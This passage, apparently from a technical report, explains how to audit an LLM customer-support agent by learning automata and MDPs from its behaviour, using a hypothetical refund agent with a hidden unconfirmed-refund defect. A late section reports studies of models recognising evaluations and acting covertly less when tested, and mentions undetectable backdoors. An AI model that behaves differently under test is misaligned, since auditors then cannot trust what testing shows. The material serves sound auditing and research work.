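| *request, request* | NONE | **NONE** | LOOKUP | NONE |

The lower row matches no other, so the learner makes it a new state. It then extends the sequence to find where *eligible* leads from there. In these new sessions the agent asks as usual and refunds after a *yes*, but the table keeps only the last output of each session, so it doesn't record the question. The finished automaton therefore has a path from *request, request, eligible, yes* to a refund without a question, which the agent has never done.

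A learner that stores whole output sequences would detect the contradiction and could stop, which is safer but produces no automaton. Rerunning the suspicious path would expose a false path if the agent were deterministic, but it gives only weak evidence here. If the agent really did skip the question in 1% of runs, a single rerun would still show it asking the question 99% of the time.

L* avoids adding spurious states only because different rows in its table always mean different states. When answers vary at random, two rows can differ even though they represent the same state. If each of the 119 queries for the refund agent has an independent 1% chance of a deviant answer, the chance of at least one is 70%. For the larger agent, with up to 53,908 queries, a rate of 1 in 10,000 makes at least one almost certain. Each deviant answer can add another state, so the learner may never finish.

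### Where the variation comes from

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of variation by the layer where they enter, using a customer-support agent as an example. The table applies these layers to the refund agent and adds the auditor's encoding.

| Source | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model happens to choose a question instead of a lookup | Always taking the likeliest token |
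| Model serving | Other customers' requests change the rounding | Special serving software |
| Hidden context | The harness adds the account history to the prompt | Identical accounts and memory |
| Parsing and retries | A malformed tool call triggers a fallback | Fixed harness version and timing |
| Tools | The database returns different results | Simulated tools |
| Encoding | *eligible* and *error* share one symbol | A finer alphabet |

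Sampling is deliberate. The language model gives each possible next token, a word or part of one, a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, looking up the order has a score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing −1.0. With these scores, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time at T = 1 and 87% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software takes the action with the highest score, so one might expect the variation to disappear.

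Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, reports giving the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because a server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The hardware rounds as it adds, so a different order gives slightly different scores for the possible next tokens. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. An outside auditor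 can neither install this software nor control how busy the server is.

Fixing the random seed doesn't remove all the variation either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports rare divergences, at a small number of token positions, in thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds.

Many such differences don't matter to an automaton, since both versions of Feynman's birthplace would get the same symbol. Problems arise when two different actions are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical effects barely change token probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly change those between 0.2 and 0.8. Long reasoning also gives small differences more chances to grow. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest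 had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points across serving set-ups, compared with at most 2 points for a model of similar size without long reasoning.

An auditor with simulated tools can narrow down why answers vary by running one sequence 50 times within an hour and another 50 times spread over a week. The cause is probably sampling or serving if the answers vary within the hour, and hidden context or a new version if they vary only between days. If the answers varied in the log but don't vary in either test, the real tools or the encoding are more likely causes.

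### How much agents vary

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the variation that comes from the language model alone. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks ten times, at temperature 1 and with simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same call. The ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool names, depending on the model. The sequences were still fairly similar, with an average score of 0.87, where 1 means identical and the score depends on how many tool names would have to change to make two sequences match. The arguments in the calls agreed less, at 0.69, and the final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

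An alphabet that ignores wording and most arguments removes most of this variation. The rest is still too much for L*, because an average of 1.6 sequences means that on some tasks the agent gave two or more answers to the same question. The models are from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact rates are out of date.

Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict whether a run succeeded. I expect that to hold for search terms and date formats, but a refund to the wrong order is also a difference in arguments. Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two tool calls, where 60% of the divergences began. On the refund agent, such a monitor would stop before the third lookup and miss the defect.

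*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores how consistently an agent orders its actions and, separately, how often it uses each one. Order needs its own measure because an agent that asked for confirmation after every refund would have the same action frequencies as one that asked before.

### Voting and sets of possible outputs

The simplest remedy is to repeat each query and record the most common output. With 11 repetitions, the refund agent's 119 queries take 1,309 sessions. How well this works depends on how dominant the usual output is (the table assumes two possible outputs):

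| Share of the usual output | Chance that the rarer one wins a vote | Chance of this in at least one of 119 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 2 billion | practically none |
| 90% | 0.03% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 25% | practically certain |

The first row works well for L* but badly for an audit, because it discards rare behaviour. Suppose the vendor replaces the fallback with an instruction in the prompt. From the third error onwards, the agent now looks up the order again in 99% of runs and refunds without asking in 1%. Voting removes those refunds, so the learner returns the three-state automaton that retries forever.

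Voting can also settle on a wrong answer. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) used language models as teachers that judge whether a word belongs to a formal language. They asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of various binary numbers was divisible by three. For several numbers it was wrong more than half the time, and in such cases more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. An agent's actions can't be wrong in this sense, because they are the behaviour being learned, but the mapper's labels can be. If the mapper uses a language model that usually labels "I can refund that for you" as ASK when the agent is announcing a refund, repeating the labelling won't help.

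Chen and colleagues' algorithm tolerates such errors by comparing two rows over many experiments. If each answer is wrong with probability η, two rows from the same state should disagree on a share 2η(1 − η) of the experiments. The algorithm assigns two rows to different states only if they disagree on more than this share plus a statistical margin. With η = 5%, the threshold is at least 9.5%. In the original refund agent, the states after no error and after one error differ on only one of the 20 experiments with up to two inputs (5%), so the algorithm would merge them. It can recover from wrong merges because its teacher always supplies a correct counterexample when the automaton is wrong, but an auditor has no such teacher.

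Another option is to record every output that occurs. After the third error, the automaton would then show the set {LOOKUP, REFUND}, even if the agent had issued an unconfirmed refund only once. But the set doesn't distinguish a refund in 1% of runs from one in 50%. Algorithms of this kind also assume that the learner sees all possible outputs. With 100 runs per cell, an output with a 1% chance of occurring appears in only 63% of cells. Two cells for the same state would therefore have different sets 46% of the time, and the learner would again create false states.

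### Markov decision processes

Keeping the frequencies requires a model in which chance is part of the behaviour. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is such a model. Someone chooses each input freely, and the system then moves at random with fixed probabilities. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in _L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes_, define it by six parts:

- a finite set of states Q
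- a finite set of inputs
- a finite set of outputs
- an initial state q₀
- a function δ, which gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and input
- a function L, which gives each state one output as its label

After two errors, a further *error* takes the new refund agent to a state labelled LOOKUP with probability 0.99 and to one labelled REFUND with probability 0.01. The original refund agent needs ten states here instead of five, because outputs belong to states and each of the original five can follow two different outputs.

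The paper's algorithm, L*-MDP, learns only deterministic MDPs. A deterministic MDP can behave randomly, but the inputs and outputs so far always determine its current state, as with deterministic Markov chains. A vendor who secretly splits sessions between two language models can break this condition, just as they can for Alergia.

### How L*-MDP works

Tappler and colleagues begin with an ideal teacher that answers output-distribution queries. The learner gives it a trace and one more input, and the teacher returns the exact probability of every output. The observation table works as in L*, except that its cells hold distributions and its rows represent traces of both inputs and outputs. The rows include outputs because the same inputs can lead a random agent to different states. For example, the agent may ask a question after the first *error* in one session and retry in another, and a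 table of inputs alone would mix the answers from those two states. With exact answers and a complete teacher, the algorithm returns the smallest correct MDP.

A real agent reveals only one output per run, so the practical version estimates the distributions by sampling:

1. The test program runs sessions aimed at cells with little data and stores every trace.
2. The learner compares rows statistically and groups those that could be the same state.
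3. It builds an MDP from the groups. A transition with too little data leads to a special state called "chaos".
4. The test program looks for disagreements between this MDP and the agent, both in new sessions and in the stored traces. The learner adds any counterexample to the table.
5. The process repeats until the chaos state is unreachable and nearly all rows fit exactly one group, or until a maximum number of rounds.

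The chaos state is useful to an auditor because it marks the places where the evidence is thin.

Two cells count as different if their frequencies differ by more than the margin in Alergia's test, or if one contains an output that the other lacks. The second rule can detect a refund that occurs 1% of the time long before the frequency test can, but it can also separate two cells for the same state because only one happened to include the rare output. More data can undo the split, since the learner regroups the rows in every round. But if the auditor's budget runs out first, the final model may still contain a false state.

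Tappler and colleagues prove convergence in the limit, as Mao and colleagues did for their modified Alergia. With enough data, the learned structure becomes correct and its probabilities approach the true ones. This theorem gives no sample size either, so an auditor has no bound on the error after 10,000 sessions. Tappler and colleagues leave the analysis that might provide one to future work. Their proof also uses a significance level that shrinks as data accumulates, but they kept it at 0.05 in their experiments because that worked better.

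### L*-MDP against IoAlergia

The experiments compared L*-MDP with IoAlergia, the passive learner for logs with inputs and outputs. Both learned from about the same total number of outputs, produced by simulated systems whose MDPs were known. The last column gives the highest probability of one event that any choice of inputs can achieve, first in the true system and then in the two learned models.

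| System | States: true / L*-MDP / IoAlergia | Traces for L*-MDP | Event and its probability: true / L*-MDP / IoAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a small grid | 35 / 35 / 21 | 391,530 | reaches goal in 11 steps: 0.96 / 0.97 / 0.23 |
| Robot on a larger grid | 72 / 72 / 31 | 515,950 | reaches goal in 14 steps: 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.02 |
| Consensus protocol | 272 / 163 / 94 | 98,064 | ends in disagreement: 0.11 / 0 / 0 |
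| Slot machine | 109 / 109 / 97 | 7,542,332 | pays the top prize: 0.36 / 0.37 / 0.40 |

L*-MDP was clearly more accurate on the grids, but the consensus protocol is more relevant to an audit. With well-chosen inputs, the protocol ends in this disagreement about one time in nine, yet the disagreement is impossible in both learned models. Tappler and colleagues explain that learning never reached many of the states because they are very unlikely to occur within a limited number of steps.

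The samples are also far larger than those in most audits. At one minute per session, the 391,530 traces for the small grid would take 272 days to collect, or about two weeks with 20 sessions in parallel.

*Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm* (Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can work with less data. It starts from a guessed model and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities until the observed traces stop becoming more likely. With 1,000 traces from a small grid, the learned model predicted new traces almost as well as the true model, while IoAlergia's model ruled out some traces that occurred. The method also allows states that the outputs don't reveal, so it could represent a secret second language model. But the auditor has to choose the number of states in advance. If the auditor chose three for the refund agent, the model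 would have no states left for an error counter.

### What a rare branch costs

To see an output with a 1% probability at least once with 95% confidence, the auditor needs n runs from the right state, where

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest such n is 299. The final L* table for the refund agent has 25 rows and five columns, and filling its 125 cells takes 119 different queries. Running each query 299 times takes 35,581 sessions. At a minute each, run one after another, they would take about 25 days. Assuming 10 cents a session, they would cost about $3,600. L*-MDP would need more cells, because each additional output can add new rows.

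This number of runs gives 95% confidence for each cell separately. If every cell had its own 1% output, seeing all of them with 95% confidence would take 772 runs per query, or 91,868 sessions in total. States that can be reached only after a rare output need even more runs. If the agent reaches a state in only 1% of runs and has a 1% output there, the auditor needs nearly 30,000 runs to see that output at least once with 95% confidence.

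Seeing a rare output still takes fewer runs than separating two states by its frequency. At a significance level of 0.05, Alergia's margin distinguishes a rate of 1% from 0% only after about 74,000 runs in each cell, or almost nine million sessions for all 119 queries.

### Asking a narrower question

Suppose the auditor only wants to know whether the agent ever refunds directly after a third error. If 299 runs of *request, error, error, error* produce no such refund, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Using all 35,581 sessions on this sequence, again with no refund, would lower that bound to about 1 in 12,000. A single recorded refund would prove that the agent can make one at that point. The bounds assume independent runs, so the auditor should spread them over several days in case the hidden context changes.

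When the auditor knows the forbidden event but not the inputs that cause it, a learned model can suggest them. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) uses L*-MDP to learn an approximate model, then calculates which inputs make the event most likely. The method tries those inputs on the real system and counts how often the event occurs. If the count contradicts the model, the method looks for the discrepancy and improves the model. The resulting estimates were usually close to the true probability. The advantage for an auditor is that the final count comes from the system itself, so a bad model can't produce a false violation. It may still suggest poor inputs and make the agent look safer than it is.

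A full model is worth learning when nobody knows which histories matter. As a compromise, an auditor can use fewer sessions by learning an automaton by majority vote and then repeating only the transitions where a refund is forbidden. For the refund agent with the 1% branch, the majority vote produces three states and twelve transitions. A refund is allowed on only one of these transitions, a *yes* while the agent is waiting for confirmation. Testing the other eleven 299 times each takes 3,289 sessions.

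But this plan would miss the refund if the auditor reached each state by its shortest path. The voted automaton treats all errors alike, so the test of *error* in the pending state would be *request, error*, and no session would reach the third error. The auditor should therefore reach each state by several paths, including some with long runs of repeated inputs.

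## Searching for counterexamples without a teacher

L* first proposed a three-state automaton for the refund agent that omitted the defect, and corrected it only because a complete teacher returned the counterexample *request, error, error, error*. An audit has no such teacher, so the test program has to search for counterexamples itself and answer "yes" if it stops without finding one. The reliability of that "yes" depends on the search method. The session counts below assume an agent that always gives the same answers to the same inputs. For an agent that doesn't, repeated sampling can multiply the counts by several hundred.

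### Random tests

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) described how to replace an equivalence query with random tests. The test program draws input sequences from a fixed probability distribution and runs each one on both the agent and the proposed automaton. If the outputs differ, the sequence goes to the learner as a counterexample. If they agree on every test, the program answers "yes". The final automaton is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it is wrong on at most a share ε of sequences drawn from that distribution.

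Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, give the number of tests for each query. For the i-th equivalence query it is

qᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε, rounded up

The formula follows from three steps:

1. If the automaton is wrong on more than a share ε of the sequences, a single test misses the error with probability below 1 − ε.
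2. All qᵢ tests then miss it with probability below (1 − ε) to the power qᵢ, which is at most δ/2ⁱ.
3. Over all the queries, the chances of a wrong "yes" add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 tests, the second 439 and the third 508. If each test is a one-minute session, the first query takes about six hours, which many auditors could manage.

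But the guarantee holds only for the distribution the tests are drawn from. The table shows how 369 tests from different distributions perform against the three-state automaton. In the last row, the fallback pays out after nine errors instead of three.

| How the program draws a test | Chance that one test exposes the defect | Chance that all 369 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Four random inputs | 1 in 256 | 24% |
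| Ten random inputs | about 1 in 12 | practically zero |
| A typical customer session | 1 in 8,000 | 95% |
| Ten random inputs, nine errors needed | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.96% |

In every row except the second, the three-state automaton is wrong on fewer than 1% of the tests. The guarantee therefore holds even if the auditor never finds the defect, because an approximately correct automaton can still lack the path that leads to it.

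The second row shows that making the tests longer is an easy improvement. A longer test is more likely to include three errors, since the agent ignores some of the inputs between them. Ye and colleagues generate each sequence by adding random symbols, with a fixed probability of stopping after each one. They found that the expected length has to be large enough to cover a relevant part of the possible sequences.

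The advantage of tests that resemble real customer sessions is that ε is then the share of real sessions the automaton gets wrong, which a shop can understand. The first query would need 29,512 tests to bring ε down to the defect's rate of 1 in 8,000. The auditor would also have to know how customers behave and how often the database fails, and an outsider mostly has to guess both.

*Bridging the Gap* (2024) applies the same guarantee to a real system, the security architecture Sancus, using a version of L# that replaces equivalence queries with sampling. Each sample pairs an actual attack with a trusted component for it to act on. The correctness theorem assumes that a Mealy machine can describe the system and that the samples follow a stated distribution. The bound therefore gives little assurance about attacks that the sampler rarely builds.

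Random tests also suit an audit because they can let a learner filter out random noise while keeping a defect that follows a counter. Ye and colleagues took several hundred random DFAs, disturbed their answers in different ways and ran a PAC learner on each disturbed device. When the disturbance was random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original DFA than the disturbed device was. When the disturbance followed a counter, the learned automaton was closer to the disturbed device. They count the second result as a failure because they wanted to recover the original DFA, but an auditor wants the learner to reproduce the refund agent's defect, which is also a counter.

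### The W-method

A systematic test set can give a stronger guarantee than random tests, at the price of a stronger assumption. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently devised the best-known one, the W-method, in the 1970s. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write it as

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

Every test starts with a sequence from P, which leads to a state of the hypothesis. It continues with up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs from the alphabet I and ends with a sequence from W, a set chosen so that for any two states of the hypothesis, at least one of its sequences produces different outputs. If the agent has at most k more states than the hypothesis and gives the predicted outputs on every test, the hypothesis is correct on every input sequence, however long.

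The proof first shows that the tests reach every state of the agent. Running sequences from P followed by sequences from W shows that the agent has at least as many states as the hypothesis. The agent has at most k other states, each within k inputs of a state already reached. The tests then use one more input to exercise every transition from every state, and sequences from W to check where each transition leads.

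For the three-state automaton of the refund agent, P contains the empty sequence, *request*, and *request, eligible*. W can consist of just the single inputs *request* and *yes*. The first of the k + 1 middle inputs repeats a transition of the hypothesis, so we can count it with the prefix, which leaves up to k free inputs. With four possible inputs and six extra states, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 possible middle sequences. After we attach the prefixes and suffixes and drop every test that is the beginning of a longer one, 81,920 sessions remain.

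| Extra states allowed | Middle sequences | Sessions | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 5 | 80 | 80 minutes |
| 2 | 21 | 320 | 5 hours |
| 6 | 5,461 | 81,920 | 57 days |
| 8 | 87,381 | 1,310,720 | 2.5 years |

The true agent has two more states than the hypothesis, so 320 sessions are certain to expose the defect. An auditor who allows for only one extra state runs 80 sessions, none with more than two errors in a row, sees no difference and accepts the wrong automaton. Choosing *error* and *yes* for W would have exposed the defect even with that allowance, because the suffix adds the third error. The two choices of W are equally good in theory, but an auditor looking for mishandled failures has reason to put failures in the suffixes.

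Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, write that there is typically no sensible way to set a small upper bound on the number of extra states to allow. A single additional yes/no variable in the software can double the number of states. But a finite test set requires some assumption about the agent, because if the longest test has N inputs, the agent could behave as predicted for N inputs and differently afterwards.

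Instead of limiting the number of states, Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the real system lies within k inputs of a state that the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that the tests of the W-method and several related methods are also complete under this assumption, but that those of three other prominent methods are not. The 320 tests for the refund agent therefore cover agents with up to 53 states instead of five, provided that no state is more than two inputs away from a known one.

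This is easier to defend in an audit report, because a developer can discuss whether any hidden behaviour starts more than two steps off the known paths, whereas few people have a view on whether their agent has nine states or ten. It doesn't help with long counters, though. If the fallback needs nine errors, its last state is eight inputs away from the nearest known one, so the bottom row of the table applies again.

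Kruger and colleagues need fewer tests because they use fewer inputs in the middle of each test. For a coffee machine with two inputs that never change the state of the hypothesis, leaving those inputs out of the middle reduces the number of tests from 112 to 12. On large industrial models, such reductions let them learn automata that could not be learned before.

On the refund agent, the same idea would hide the defect. In the three-state hypothesis, *error* never changes the state, since it either does nothing or leads back to the pending state. A rule that drops such inputs would drop the only input that leads to the unconfirmed refund. Kruger and colleagues' method keeps the full alphabet for the last two middle inputs, but that allows only two errors in a row unless the suffix adds a third. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind the smaller test sets can't be checked on a black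 box, so their program mixes several sets and favors those that have already produced counterexamples.

### Black-box checking

An auditor who wants to know about unconfirmed refunds doesn't need the whole automaton. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, proposed checking a rule on every intermediate hypothesis, so that the search can stop at the first real violation. The procedure has four steps:

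1. The learner builds a hypothesis from output queries.
2. A model checker, a program that searches an automaton for paths that break a rule, examines the hypothesis.
3. If it finds such a path, the test program runs it on the agent. Either the agent breaks the rule and the search is over, or the run is a counterexample and the learner returns to step 1.
4. If the hypothesis obeys the rule, the program compares it with the agent by the W-method, first allowing no extra states, then one, then two. Any difference sends the learner back to step 1.

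The three-state hypothesis for the refund agent satisfies the rule, so the procedure goes straight to step 4. L*'s table already contains the answers to the first 20 tests. The next 80 reveal no counterexample, but the 320 after them include *request, error, error, error*. That session is both a counterexample to the hypothesis and a violation of the rule, so the auditor can stop without completing the five-state automaton.

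Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, measured how much this saves. They used 77 automata that other researchers had learned from network protocols, Bluetooth devices and industrial controllers. These automata contained 310 known violations of safety rules. They also added a monitor that checks every session, including the learner's own queries, against the rules. On average, a run found 278 of the 310 violations. For the 118 violations in models that ordinary learning could complete, black-box checking needed on average 3% of the queries that ordinary learning needed, and never more than 53%.

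Black-box checking saves few queries when there are few violations to find. For systems that satisfied at least one of their rules, it needed on average 92% as many queries as ordinary learning to finish learning the system, and sometimes it needed more. Auditing an agent that passes will therefore take about as many queries as learning its full automaton.

The experiments were also easier than an audit would be. Pellen and colleagues simulated the systems from known models, which responded instantly and deterministically. They stopped searching as soon as the hypothesis matched the known model, but an auditor cannot tell when a hypothesis is correct. They estimate that the same experiments would have taken decades on real implementations.

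A verdict of "no violation" is only as reliable as the last round of tests, and Waga (2020) notes in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that it is not always correct. Peled and colleagues explain that when the system's size is unknown, the verdict means that either the system obeys the rule, or the system and its shortest violation both exceed a bound that grows with testing time. An auditor who has run all 81,920 tests without finding a difference could report that either the automaton is right or the agent has at least ten states.

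### Combination locks

No procedure can avoid this limit in the worst case. Peled and colleagues prove this with a combination lock, similar to the ten-input lock used to show why L* needs counterexamples. Their lock has n states and p possible inputs. Any wrong input sends it back to the start, and the forbidden behaviour is possible only in the last state.

Suppose a tester declares the system safe after fewer than pⁿ⁻¹ inputs. There are pⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of n − 1 inputs, so at least one never occurred in the tests. A lock with that combination would have produced the same outputs, and the tester would have declared it safe too. Every deterministic method therefore needs at least pⁿ⁻¹ inputs in the worst case.

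Peled and colleagues call combination locks pathological and show that for almost all randomly generated machines, a violation takes only polynomial time to find. But agents aren't randomly generated. People deliberately write retry limits, lockouts and escalation rules into harnesses, and each of these counts up to a threshold before it acts. If the refund agent's fallback took nine errors to trigger, the auditor would need about 3.1 million random ten-input tests for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take about six years at one minute per test.

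A retry counter is easy to test for because it is a lock whose combination is the same input repeated. An auditor can run the retry loop of the three-state hypothesis 20 times in a single session, which exposes a fallback after any number of errors up to 20. The hypothesis has nine transitions that lead back to their own state, so nine sessions test them all. This gives no guarantee, because it would miss a fallback that needs alternating errors and messages. But it takes very little effort and covers the kind of counter that programmers most often write.

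Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021) automate such guesses in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*. When a hypothesis satisfies the rule, their program checks it against a stricter rule before starting the slow comparison with the real system. Paths that break the stricter rule make good tests because the hypothesis is often wrong about them. On a simulated car transmission, this made black-box checking up to 66% faster.

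For the refund agent, the stricter rule could be "no unconfirmed refund, and never more than three lookups in a row". The three-state hypothesis violates this rule on the path *request, error, error, error*, where it predicts a fourth lookup. Running that path on the agent produces the unconfirmed refund in one session. If the limit were two lookups, the path would end after the second error. The agent does make a third lookup there, as the hypothesis predicts, so the auditor would learn nothing new.

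### Replaying the deployment log

If the auditor also has a log of inputs and outputs, the log can supply counterexamples without new sessions. The test program feeds the inputs of each logged session to the hypothesis and compares the predicted outputs with the recorded ones. Of 8,000 refund requests, 7,999 match the three-state hypothesis. In the remaining one, the hypothesis predicts a fourth LOOKUP, but the log shows a REFUND.

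The auditor should rerun the mismatched session on the agent before drawing conclusions, because the mismatch can also come from an encoding error, a badly split session or a version of the agent that the vendor has since replaced. If the rerun confirms the mismatch, L* can use the session as a counterexample, and the auditor has also found a violation that happened to a real customer.

Replay also settles which test distribution to use, because the logged sessions come from the agent's real use. If all 8,000 sessions had matched and were independent, the auditor could have said with 95% confidence that the automaton mispredicts fewer than one real session in 2,700. This calculation requires held-out sessions, so after a correction the auditor should run the next check on a later part of the log.

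A log shows only the behaviour that customers have already triggered. A log of 300 sessions has a 4% chance of containing the three errors. Jeppu and colleagues point out that it is hard to devise a workload that exercises all of a system's behaviour, especially when the system has several components whose interactions are unknown. The refund agent is such a case because its defect appears only when the database fails in a particular way. Chat records alone don't help, because they lack the lookup results that the program would have to feed to the hypothesis.

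Small changes to logged sessions can reveal behaviour that the log doesn't contain. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) supplements systematic tests with a fuzzer, a program that randomly alters known inputs, to find more counterexamples. About one refund request in 420 has two errors and then succeeds, with the inputs *request, error, error, eligible, yes*. There are 15 ways to replace one of these five inputs with another, and one of them turns *eligible* into a third *error*. A log of 300 sessions has a 51% chance of containing such a request, and if it does, trying all 15 replacements is enough to find the defect. A language model could also suggest changes, much as AgentEval does when it disturbs a conversation at a boundary, but the 15 replacements are easier to list and repeat.

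### Is the tested agent the deployed one?

All the tests above, except the log replay, show how the agent behaves towards a test program. If the language model can tell a test from a customer, the agent may in effect be two machines, and these tests reach only one of them. The auditor could run all 81,920 sessions of the W-method and learn a perfect automaton of the agent's behaviour under test, which might not match its behaviour with customers.

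Language models can often tell whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both sources. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Both people and models did better on agents' transcripts than on ordinary chats. OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports increased signs that the model knows when it is being evaluated.

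There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models acted covertly less often when their reasoning mentioned being evaluated than when it didn't, and that this link was causal. Some of the drop may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

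These experiments concern deception and similar misconduct, and nobody has shown that a support agent handles refunds differently under test. It could if the faulty fallback is an instruction in the prompt, because the language model then decides each time whether to follow it, and signs that the customer is a test program could affect that decision. If the fallback is ordinary code in the harness, it pays out after the third error whether or not the model detects the test.

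Many features of L*'s queries could reveal to a model that it is being tested. L* sends the same sentence hundreds of times, confirms refunds that nobody has requested and abandons most conversations halfway. An auditor can make the sessions look more natural with realistic names, order histories and pauses, and can vary the wording once the automaton is complete. These measures have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger that no efficient black-box test will find.

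The deployment log provides the best check for less deliberate differences between tests and deployment. If the agent always asks for confirmation in tests but doesn't ask 5% of real customers, 59 logged sessions have a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch with the learned automaton. The auditor can then repeat a mismatched session word for word in the test environment. If the agent asks for confirmation in every repetition, the tests and the deployment differ in something that the alphabet leaves out. This could be the agent recognising the test, the customer's account history or a changed version of the agent. A log of ordinary size contains too few cases for this comparison if the behaviour is as rare as the refund agent's defect.

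## Turning a learned automaton into an audit finding

Once the auditor has an automaton of the refund agent, a program can search it in well under a second to answer the audit question of whether the agent ever refunds without asking. Most of the work is establishing whether that answer also holds for the agent itself.

### Searching for a forbidden path

The rule becomes a DFA with four states: "not asked", "asked", "confirmed" and "broken". ASK leads from "not asked" to "asked", and a *yes* then leads to "confirmed". A REFUND from "confirmed" leads back to "not asked", but a REFUND from "not asked" or "asked" leads to "broken", which the DFA never leaves. All other events leave the state unchanged.

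The program runs this DFA in step with the agent's automaton and records each pair of states it reaches. If it tries short input sequences first, it finds the shortest violation:

| Input | Output | Agent's state | Rule's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | q0 | not asked |
| *request* | LOOKUP | q1 | not asked |
| *error* | LOOKUP | q2 | not asked |
| *error* | LOOKUP | q3 | not asked |
| *error* | REFUND | q0 | **broken** |

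Pairing five states with four gives 20 possible pairs, but the search reaches only six before it stops. On the three-state automaton that retries forever, it reaches three pairs, none of which is "broken".

*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study, uses the same construction. The search time grows only linearly with the number of pairs. The automaton doesn't have to be complete. One of their industrial controllers has 3,966 states, yet hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 rules.

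The method suits rules that a finite session can break, which Shijubo and colleagues call safety rules. "Every confirmed refund eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because the refund could still arrive after the session ends, but the auditor can make it one by adding a deadline.

### A violating path is only a lead

Merging can join the beginning of one trace to the end of another. Suppose the vendor removes the faulty fallback and adds a second lookup after the customer's *yes*, so that nobody collects the same refund twice. The log of actions contains two sessions:

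- LOOKUP, ASK (the customer leaves without answering)
- LOOKUP, ASK, LOOKUP, REFUND

If the auditor merges states by last action, as Cho and colleagues do, all the lookups become one state, and either ASK or REFUND can follow it. The model therefore accepts LOOKUP, REFUND, which joins the start of the first session to the end of the second. The search reports an unconfirmed refund, although the agent asked in both sessions.

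Busany, Maoz and Yulazari, in *Size and Accuracy in Model Inference*, show the same effect in a log of five traces. With k = 1, k-tails accepts a sequence of three commands that appears in none of the traces. Raising k to 2 removes the false sequence but increases the model's total number of states and transitions from 51 to 69. Their variant of k-tails lets the user raise k for selected events only, and raising it for one event removes the sequence while adding just one state. An auditor of refunds could raise k just for LOOKUP.

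The auditor should first look for the path in the log, because even a better model doesn't prove a violation. If a recorded session follows the path, and the raw messages rule out an encoding error or a badly split session, the violation has happened and the auditor no longer needs the automaton as evidence. If no session follows it, the auditor runs the path on the agent, as in black-box checking. An auditor who can neither find the path in the log nor run it should report it as a question for the vendor. Verdicts from language models need the same caution, since Lin and colleagues could confirm only about half of AgentEval's suspected boundary faults by hand.

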